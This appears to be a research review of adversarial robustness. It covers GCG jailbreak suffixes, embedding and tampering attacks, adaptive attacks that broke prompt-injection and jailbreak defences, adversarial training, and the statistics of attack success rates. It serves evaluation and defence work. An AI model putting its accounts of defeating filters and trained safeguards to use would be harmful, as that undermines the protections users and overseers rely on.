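Small perturbations often exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly change features. Crawford and colleagues expect many perturbations to do both. Their method assumes that retrained copies learn the same features, which they concede may not hold for some designs.

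Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, while examples built not to fool the copies went back to the original label about 86% of the time. Both prove a weakness if the attacker controls the exact pixels, but the second kind is much less useful to an attacker whose image will be cropped or photographed again.

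Sharpness-aware minimisation brings only a small gain because it removes many bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. Crawford and colleagues followed the gradients of the copies to estimate how large a change has to be to fool a network through its features. The average was about 3 brightness levels with either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, and about 13 with adversarial training.

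*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another explanation for the noise. A network can store more features than it has units by letting the features' internal directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose that 50 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target. A perturbation that does this looks like noise because the 50 features have nothing in common except the overlap.

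In small networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker, because Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed. They could only show that more robust versions of the classifier had activations that were easier to break down into separate features, which they took as a sign of less superposition.

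These accounts differ on why ordinary networks respond to noise-like patterns, but none supports dismissing a successful attack because its perturbation looks meaningless. The patterns can cause errors even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and traces the ordinary models' errors to non-robust features.

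### Why a recognisable perturbation is only a hint

If robust models tend to have recognisable perturbations, a recognisable perturbation might be a sign of robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) gives some support for this. Classifiers trained directly to have gradients that make sense to people became significantly more robust, and their robustness increased as the gradients aligned better with human perception.

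However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that as robustness increases, gradients look more meaningful up to an intermediate level of robustness and less meaningful beyond it. A weakly robust model and an extremely robust one can therefore have gradients that look equally meaningful.

A perturbation's appearance also depends on its direction, while robustness depends on how far the attacker must go in that direction. For example, when the linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 3 has a total of 0.9, the attacker must move each feature by 0.15 to change its prediction. If its constant were lower by 0.6, the total would be 0.3 and a move of 0.05 would be enough. The best perturbation has the same direction in both cases, so it would look the same apart from its strength.

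Attacks on the *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence with no limit on perturbation size produced recognisable pictures, although the defence was weak within the usual limit. A recognisable perturbation is a reason to test a model further, but judging the model's robustness still requires measuring how large a perturbation is needed to fool it.

### What optimised strings do inside a language model

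Strings found by GCG are mostly unreadable, so their wording gives few clues about how they work. Researchers have instead looked at attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 GCG strings for Gemma2-2B, a small open model, optimising each for a single harmful request. They then tried the strings on 741 requests. Most strings worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%, so the search had found something more general than a way to get one request answered.

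They then blocked attention between different parts of the prompt and checked which attacks still worked. Almost every attack failed when the few formatting tokens that separate the user's message from the reply could not attend to the attack string. When they instead copied the activations at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Successful strings supplied at least 1.5 times as much of the information reaching those tokens as other kinds of added text did, and the influence of the harmful request almost vanished. Strings with a stronger effect tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

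Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured a model's attention to the harmful request, relative to its attention when the prompt contains no attack. Over 2,000 steps of GCG against Gemma2-9B, the median across the model's attention components fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. The adversarial string was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length cannot explain the fall. The same pattern appeared in four models and with two other types of attack, one that refines readable prompts and one that fills the prompt with example conversations.

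Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding to build a defence that weakens the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the formatting tokens. On a set of 1,500 GCG prompts for each model, attack success fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on general tests fell by about two points at most.

This is good evidence that many of these strings depend on the mechanism, but not that the models have no other weakness. Some of the attacks still worked, and the strings were optimised against the unmodified models, so a new search might find strings that avoid the blocked link. Handwritten jailbreak prompts also dominated the formatting tokens much less than GCG strings did, which suggests they work at least partly in another way. The defence was tested only on GCG.

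Hu and colleagues propose a defence that sharpens the model's attention, and its results are similarly hard to interpret. The defence may draw attention back to the harmful request, so that the model refuses. But they point out that it may also concentrate attention on the attack text, so that the model loses track of the request and gives no useful harmful answer. Either effect would lower the attack's success rate, so a lower rate alone doesn't show which one occurred.

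### Attacks on embeddings and activations

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and each layer then computes further lists of numbers called activations. A text attacker can only choose among the embeddings of existing tokens, whereas an embedding attack can change the numbers freely. An activation attack changes the values at a later layer. Embedding and activation attacks can both use small gradient steps, as PGD does on images.

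If an embedding attack is allowed to reach every token's embedding, it can reach every text of the same length, plus a vast number of points that match no text. Its failure is stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of a text attack, because the search covers more and has better gradients to follow, but it is not proof, since the search may get stuck. Its success is weaker evidence of vulnerability to text attacks, because the point it finds may not correspond to any text. If the attack is allowed to move embeddings only slightly, the permitted set may contain no other tokens, and a failure is then little evidence of robustness to text attacks.

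Suppose a model has only two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and the attacker controls one token. The table shows three versions of the model, which differ in where they misbehave.

| Embeddings that cause misbehaviour | Attack on the embedding, from −1 to +1 | Attack with real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Succeeds at 0.4 | Fails, because neither token is in the range |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Succeeds at 0.9 | Succeeds with the token at +1 |
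| None between −1 and +1 | Fails everywhere | Fails |

In the first version, the embedding attack succeeds, but no user could reproduce that success by typing. Rounding 0.4 to the nearest token gives +1, which is harmless. The attack also succeeds in the second version, where text users can exploit the weakness, so its success doesn't distinguish the two versions. In the third version, a complete search of the range rules out both tokens.

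Longer inputs make the first result harder to dismiss. If the attacker controls ten tokens and the model reacts to their average, seven tokens at +1 and three at −1 give 0.4, so a text attack now exists. Similarly, some combination of tokens may produce an activation that no single token produces, and nobody can check every combination.

### Finite and continuous attackability

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measured this gap for their sentiment classifier. Finite attackability is the share of sentences for which at least one paraphrase from a given list changes the classifier's answer while staying close enough in meaning. Continuous attackability is the share for which the answer would change if the attacker could move in any direction, including to blends of paraphrases that match no real sentence. They estimated continuous attackability with a linear approximation of the model.

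The experiment used 185 financial sentences, with a median of 35 paraphrases each. At the largest limits on meaning, finite attackability reached 0.11 with four paraphrases per sentence, 0.31 with 25, and 0.39 with all of them. The continuous estimate reached 0.97.

The true vulnerability to paraphrases is probably between 0.39 and 0.97. The finite search, which gave 0.39, probably missed successful attacks because its paraphrases barely covered the direction that most affects the classifier's output. The continuous estimate of 0.97 was too high because it relied on a linear approximation, and real paraphrases had to move further than predicted to change the classifier's answer. The continuous estimate was more useful for ranking sentences. It separated those that some paraphrase could flip from the rest with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

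### Tampering as a conservative test

An evaluator with full access can also change the model's parameters. If the parameters are public, attackers can do the same, but for other models this is a stress test under harsher conditions than they are expected to face.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined how well tampering attacks predict the success of prompt attacks. They made 65 versions of the open model Llama 3 8B using eight methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each version and measured how much each attack raised the score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. The tampering attacks changed embeddings or activations, deleted some parameters, or briefly fine-tuned the model.

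| Model | Score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper-resistant training | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back nearly all the knowledge that circuit breakers seem to have removed if only prompt attacks are considered. The extra training probably uncovered knowledge that was still there rather than teaching it again, because a single fine-tuning step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

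The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Against a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks can achieve, but a prompt attack can occasionally do better because it is not a special case of a change to the parameters.

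Milder tampering was more useful for predicting which models were weaker. The success of attacks that changed embeddings or activations, deleted parameters, or fine-tuned on unrelated text correlated with the success of prompt attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all attacks and models, which suggests that different attacks often exploit related weaknesses.

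Che and colleagues tested this prediction only on models derived from Llama 3 8B, and the link was much weaker when they used the results to predict scores on a different biology test. In a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

A model can also resist tampering because it no longer works properly. The tamper-resistant model in the table had the lowest score after attack, but its conversation score was 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tampering tests, therefore measures a model's general abilities after tampering as well as its harmful answers.

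## What changes when the attacker studies the defence?

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. A static attack, such as a list of prompts that worked on older models, stays the same whatever the defence. A developer who tests with a static attack knows beforehand what the defence has to stop, so the defence may stop that attack and no others.

A made-up example shows how much the order of moves matters. Suppose there are three possible defences and three possible attacks, with these attack success rates:

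| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Defence 2 | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| Defence 3 | 90% | 70% | 0% |

A defender who chooses after seeing the attack can always cut its success rate to 0%, but an attacker who chooses after seeing the defence can always find an attack that succeeds 90% of the time.

Real defenders usually choose first. They put a system into use, and attackers then try whatever they like against it. A static evaluation reverses this order because the attack was there before the defence. An adaptive evaluation tries to estimate the highest number in the defence's row:

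max over attacks a of s(d, a)

Here s(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against defence d.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no designers of defences for image classifiers did adaptive testing in 2017, and that nearly all did by 2020. To check how good this testing was, they attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but the team still substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence within the threat model its designers had chosen.

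Designers often tested a new defence with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, without changing the attack. One defence, for example, flagged an image as adversarial if adding random noise changed the classifier's scores by an unusual amount. Its designers averaged their attack over the noise, as the research on random defences recommended. But standard attacks produce images whose scores change either more or less under noise than those of natural images, so the defence flagged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same scores as a natural image from another class. This cut accuracy to 17%, and to 0% when they also averaged over the noise.

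Another defence combined several models, four loss terms and a detector, and its designers had attacked all of it at once without success. Only one of the loss terms had much influence on the answer, and an attack on that term alone, adjusted to evade the detector, reduced accuracy to 1%. All thirteen new attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and none needed a new technique.

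A reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' NeurIPS 2020 paper objected that it mainly covered defences without adversarial training. The objection is fair, since adversarial training had held up best in earlier re-evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues judged the evidence for the thirteen defences worthless, but did not say the same of the ideas behind them. They also concluded that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar view by building 576 attacks from the parts of known ones. Which attack did best depended heavily on the data, the model and the threat model.

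### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models then went back to static tests. According to Nasr and colleagues, most designers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections either reused published lists of attack prompts or ran generic attacks with small budgets. In October 2025 the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences of four kinds. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

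| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers keep the model on the user's task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Developers fine-tune the model on examples of attacks | Circuit breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, Meta SecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate detector checks what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor 90–94%, PIGuard 71% |
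| Secret knowledge | The system runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON 95%; under Data Sentinel the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence |

Every attack ran in a loop, proposing candidate texts, scoring them, selecting the best, and using those to propose better ones. Four kinds of attacker carried out these steps differently.

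- The gradient attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The team used it only on RPO, where it reached 96%.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model made five attempts at each goal and saw the target's reply and a score after each one. It did this in 32 separate sessions, and training then adjusted its parameters towards whatever had scored well. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
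- The search attack kept a pool of past attempts. One language model rewrote the promising ones and another graded the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch what the target did after each attempt.

The team checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated search can learn to fool its scorer instead of the target.

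Meta SecAlign, a language model fine-tuned to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads, shows the sharpest contrast. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which someone tries to hijack an AI agent while it uses tools such as email to do a user's task. The search attack reached 96%. *PISmith* (2026) reports a similar gap on a smaller version of the model. Three generic search attacks averaged 11% to 21% success on the first attempt, while an attacker trained against the model succeeded on 87% of first attempts and achieved every goal within ten. Running an optimiser is therefore not enough to make an evaluation adaptive.

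The attack success rate against circuit breakers has risen as attacks have improved. The trained attacker reached 100%, up from the 2% and 23% that Geisler and colleagues had measured. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites separate work that also reached 100%, by making three changes to the embedding attack from the original evaluation of circuit breakers.

A static test can also be too weak to show whether a defence works. The standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so any defence tested on that model would have had a 0% attack success rate. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

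Nasr and colleagues had results from both the search attack and the competition for 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one, partly because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison shows that successful attacks can exist even when a search fails, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

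### Effort, comparability and casual attackers

One objection is that real attackers may not have as much computing power as Nasr and colleagues give theirs. The team accepts that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography, but does not count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

The objection is much weaker here because the successful attacks needed few queries. For every combination of model and defence on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

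Cost could still matter against a stronger defence, because an attacker who expects to lose money may not try. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works this out for a game in which the defender commits first and both sides then race to find a weakness. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses and μ the rate at which the defender repairs them. The attacker gives up when m × μ reaches a threshold:

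θ = v × r / c

Here v is the value of a successful attack to the attacker, r is the productivity of the attacker's search, and c is the cost of that search. Below the threshold, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμ/θ), so a defender a quarter of the way to the threshold still faces a 50% chance. As the defender gets better at finding weaknesses, the attacker may at first put in more effort. To use the model, a developer has to estimate the attacker's gains and costs, and those estimates can be no more reliable than the attacks used to make them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness against computing effort, did not test attacks tailored to a defence and says that such attacks would probably give tighter bounds.

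A second limit is that the scores can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's own test, so success against StruQ meant making the model print a fixed phrase, while success on AgentDojo meant making an agent take an action. Results also depend on the base model. With Spotlighting, the search attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% on GPT-5 Mini, though the team predicts that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well. They also conclude that prompting defences add no robustness to an undefended model. That seems at odds with the results on GPT-5 Mini, where the attack's success rate fell from 75% with no defence to 47% with Spotlighting. However, each figure rests on one search per scenario, and the team reports that results vary a lot between runs.

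Filters may still be worth having against casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues agree, and call them a useful but limited part of a wider defence. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, cut the search attack's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, and the team doubts that it would stay resistant if it were retuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. In *New prompt injection papers*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) doubted that reliable defences would arrive soon. He preferred to restrict what an agent can do, so that no unsupervised agent combines untrusted input, private data and the power to act on the outside world.

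The twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested did not include systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection cannot change the plan and would fail in most of their scenarios. These systems suit fewer tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive attacker against nine set-ups meant to keep embedded secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the check works, but only for one narrow goal and against one attacker.

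For defences that check an agent's actions against a fixed policy, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing with an attacker who knows the policy. According to the paper, an attack success rate that stayed near zero under strong, optimised attacks of this kind would be evidence of a real improvement over earlier defences.

### Training on fixed attacks and training in the loop

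Meta SecAlign, StruQ and circuit breakers all learned from examples of attacks. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it does too, and it has survived much better. The difference lies in when the trainer computes the attacks. Training on a fixed set solves

min over parameters θ of the average L(f_θ(x + δ₀), y)

where δ₀ is a perturbation found beforehand, often against a different model. Training in the loop solves

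min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

so the trainer searches for a new worst perturbation each time the parameters change.

The linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 3 shows how training on a fixed set of perturbations can fail. On an input with a total of 0.9 and a limit of 0.2 per feature, the worst perturbation is (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2), which brings the total to −0.3. Suppose training on that one perturbation changes the second weight from −1 to 5 and adjusts the constant so that the total on the original input stays at 0.9. The old perturbation now changes the total by −0.4 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 0, so the model looks robust. But lowering all three features by 0.2 now brings the total to 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1, so the model is weaker than before. Training in the loop would find this new perturbation at the next step. If the total stays at 0.9, the model can resist every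 perturbation within the limit only if the absolute values of its weights sum to less than 4.5.

Meta SecAlign was trained on injections from a template that pasted an unrelated instruction before or after the user's data. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), led by Meta SecAlign's first author, concede that adaptive attacks beat that model more than 95% of the time. They changed the training in two ways. First, at each step, another language model refines an injection against the current model, and training uses the best of 240 attempts. Second, they changed the training objective. The old one penalised the model for drifting from the undefended model's behaviour on injected inputs, which is the behaviour that needed to change. The new one compares the model's behaviour with the undefended model's answer to the same input without the injection.

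With 800 attempts per task, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against the new model and 78.8% against Meta SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3% against the new model and 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. The new model's performance on ordinary tasks did not noticeably fall. Training other models on the saved injections, without generating new ones, also lowered attack success rates by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. The strength of the training attacks therefore matters as well as their timing.

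### Go programs that lost again

Adversarial training helps a model resist the attacks that the training loop can find. Its protection against other attacks is easier to judge in the board game Go, where the rules limit what an attacker can do and the winner is never in dispute. The best Go programs also play far better than any human. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. One member of the team learned to carry out this attack by hand.

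In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of defending Go programs against adversarial attacks. The attackers could query a program's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

| Defence | Old attack's win rate | New attack's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made ring positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
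| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% | 26% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | Not given |

KataGo's developer first retrained the program, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that attacker against the new version, and it won again with a slight variation on its old method. When the developer added positions from later attacks to the training data, the researchers found another version of the attacker that won 56% of games even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

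Each round of the second defence trained the program until it reliably beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The program learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but it did not learn the general idea of a ring. The new attacks changed details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human player.

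Nine rounds are very few compared with adversarial training on images, which computes a fresh perturbation for every example at every step. The attacks also took 18 times as much computing as the defence in total. Tseng and colleagues suggest that attacks needing less computing might allow enough variety to close the gap. The hardening did increase the computing needed for an attack. A newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

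### When a failed adaptive attack deserves belief

That 4% would have looked like robustness if nobody had tried another attacker. The attacker from the last of the nine rounds, which used at least five times as much computing, won 42% of its games against the same program even at 65,536 steps. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when several attackers have tried from different starting points, and when the evaluator reports how long each one ran and whether it was still improving when it stopped. The evaluator should also have shown that the attack succeeds against the undefended model and ruled out a broken optimiser.

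The strength of the evidence also depends on who tried to break the defence. Designers know their defence best, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time attacking it by hand. But the designers of most of the thirteen image defences had tried adaptive attacks and still missed weaknesses that outsiders found, so Nasr and colleagues also advise releasing the defence in a form that other people can easily attack. Tramèr and colleagues held that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now devise new attack algorithms, and concludes that any new defence should at least survive such agents.

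An attacker's knowledge of the defence can change the result a good deal. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, when it was given no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it was given the full design. Participants in the human competition did not know which defences they faced, so if they had failed, that would have been weaker evidence of robustness than failure by people who had read the papers.

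The 8.8% that Chen and colleagues report is strong on several of these points. One team member had built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues, and the attacker had 800 attempts per task and access to the user's request and the surrounding data. The main tests assume that the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, because attacks that use them tend to produce unreadable text that a filter can catch. The team has since released the parameters, so outsiders can check that assumption, and human attackers can look for what the automated searches missed.

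## What does an attack success rate mean once effort is counted?

In Chen and colleagues' evaluation, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded at least once on 8.8% of tasks. The same model would probably show a much lower rate with one attempt per task, and might show a much higher one with 80,000. Readers can learn little about robustness from a success rate without knowing the number of attempts.

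### Attempts, goals and budgets

Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across 30 requests. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The success rate per goal (here, per request) depends on how the evaluator combines the ten attempts. It is 30% if a request counts when at least one of its ten attempts succeeds (the success rate within k attempts, with k = 10). It is about 5% if only one attempt, chosen in advance, counts for each request.

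Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that work, but papers usually report the share of goals achieved. An evaluator can therefore raise the rate just by making it easier to succeed on a goal.

For a single goal, the effect of more attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt has the same chance p of working and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

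1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts at a goal with a 1% chance per try | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

A model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 will therefore probably comply at least once if someone asks 100 times.

### Why the formula often fails

The formula holds for one goal with a fixed chance of success per attempt, so using an average rate in it can give a very wrong answer. Suppose two models each have a success rate of 1% per attempt, averaged over 100 requests. On the first model, every request has a 1% chance of working. On the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker can expect to succeed on about 63 requests on the first model and exactly one on the second. Whenever the chance of success differs between goals, putting the average rate into the formula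 overestimates what repeated attempts will achieve.

The attempts may also be copies of each other. If an attacker sends the same prompt to a model that always picks its most probable next token, 100 tries give no more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of different replies by the number of attempts for each goal, then taking the median over all goals. In the paper's main experiments this median was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every attempt on a typical goal produced a new reply.

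Attempts can also influence each other. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, but will do worse if the provider suspends their account after a few suspicious requests.

### Comparing unequal budgets

In one published comparison of jailbreaks on the open model Llama 2 13B, a method called generation exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, it collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and counted a request as broken if the best of them was harmful. GCG had one reply per request. As the table above shows, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

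Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 replies at every setting on two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at almost all settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random, because many requests went from almost no chance of success per reply to a small chance, which added up over repeated attempts. Most of the method's apparent strength came from the number of replies.

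They also tested plain repetition with no jailbreak. A large study had reported that Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of 160 requests when asked once, and that the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% within about 50 tries. Repeating each request 50 times without a jailbreak, with very random sampling, reached 83%. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges, but most of the other jailbreaks in the large study scored below 60%. A new jailbreak that gets many tries should at least beat plain repetition.

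Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can also depend on the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt per request, making random changes to the text worked less often than using a trained attacker model, but by 15 attempts the random changes worked more often.

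Some evaluators now report the number of attacks allowed along with the success rate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker by the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often a prompt injection takes over a model within 15 attacks. The lowest rate was 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts are independent and the odds of success in each scenario are fixed, a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks implies a rate of at most about 14% within 100. An attacker who adapts between attempts could exceed that.

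### What zero successes in n trials rule out

When an attack never succeeds, the measured rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. At a higher rate, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so about 3/n is an upper limit on the true rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

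After 0 successes in 1,000 attempts, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.997^1000, or 95%. This is the worst case consistent with the data, not a forecast. A reader who began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would put the chance at about 50%. Neither figure is reassuring if one success can do serious harm and attackers can easily make 1,000 attempts.

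By the same rule, the program code that let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks has a leak rate of at most 0.02% under attacks of that kind.

The limit covers only further random draws from the same pool of attacks. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were 20 attack prompts, each tried on 50 requests. The evaluator then has only 20 draws for predicting how a new prompt from the same source would do, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 14%. A different kind of attack isn't in the pool, so the rule gives no limit for it. Meta SecAlign's designers could not have predicted how well the search attack of Nasr and colleagues would do, however often they repeated their own attack.

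### Forecasting from small tests to large ones

An attacker can make far more attempts than an evaluator can afford to test, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted a power law to the success rate of repeated random variations on a request. If S is the share of requests broken within N attempts, then

−log S = a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the type of input. The fit was good for many models and made it possible to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples.

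The power law was puzzling because the chance that one request survives k independent attempts falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the exponential fall for individual requests and explained the difference. Suppose the chances of success per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large set of requests. The average share that survives k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1), so 10% survive nine attempts and 1% survive 99. The easy requests break early, so those left increasingly have a very low chance of success per attempt. The paper also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only when the distribution of these chances itself follows a power law near zero. Llama 3 8B didn't fit the law because every request broke within the allowed number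 of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

Feng and colleagues used this idea to predict success within 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. They fit a curve to the odds of all the requests, which yields a number α that is smaller when more requests have odds near zero. The forecast is

success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. If every request were equally likely to break on each attempt, the forecast would be over 99.9%. In their tests, the forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They stress that the fitted numbers describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and may change if any of these changes.

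It is still unclear whether the power law holds at very large budgets. Some researchers had reported that success speeds up late in the process. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and attributes the late speed-up to the limited size of the test sets. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, the rest of the curve depends only on that request, and the chance that it remains unbroken falls exponentially as the budget grows. On a longer list with harder requests, the speed-up would come later.

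In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of scale. They used a small sample of queries to try to predict how bad the worst of many different queries would be.

1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. For one exact harmful reply, this can come directly from the model's token probabilities, so even tiny values are measurable.
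2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-worst has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour and the worst has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent halves from −6 to −3 between the one-in-100 query and the one-in-1,000 query. If the line holds, it halves again with each further tenfold step. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of 10^(−1.5), or 3%, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of 10^(−0.75), or 18%. Sampling one reply to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

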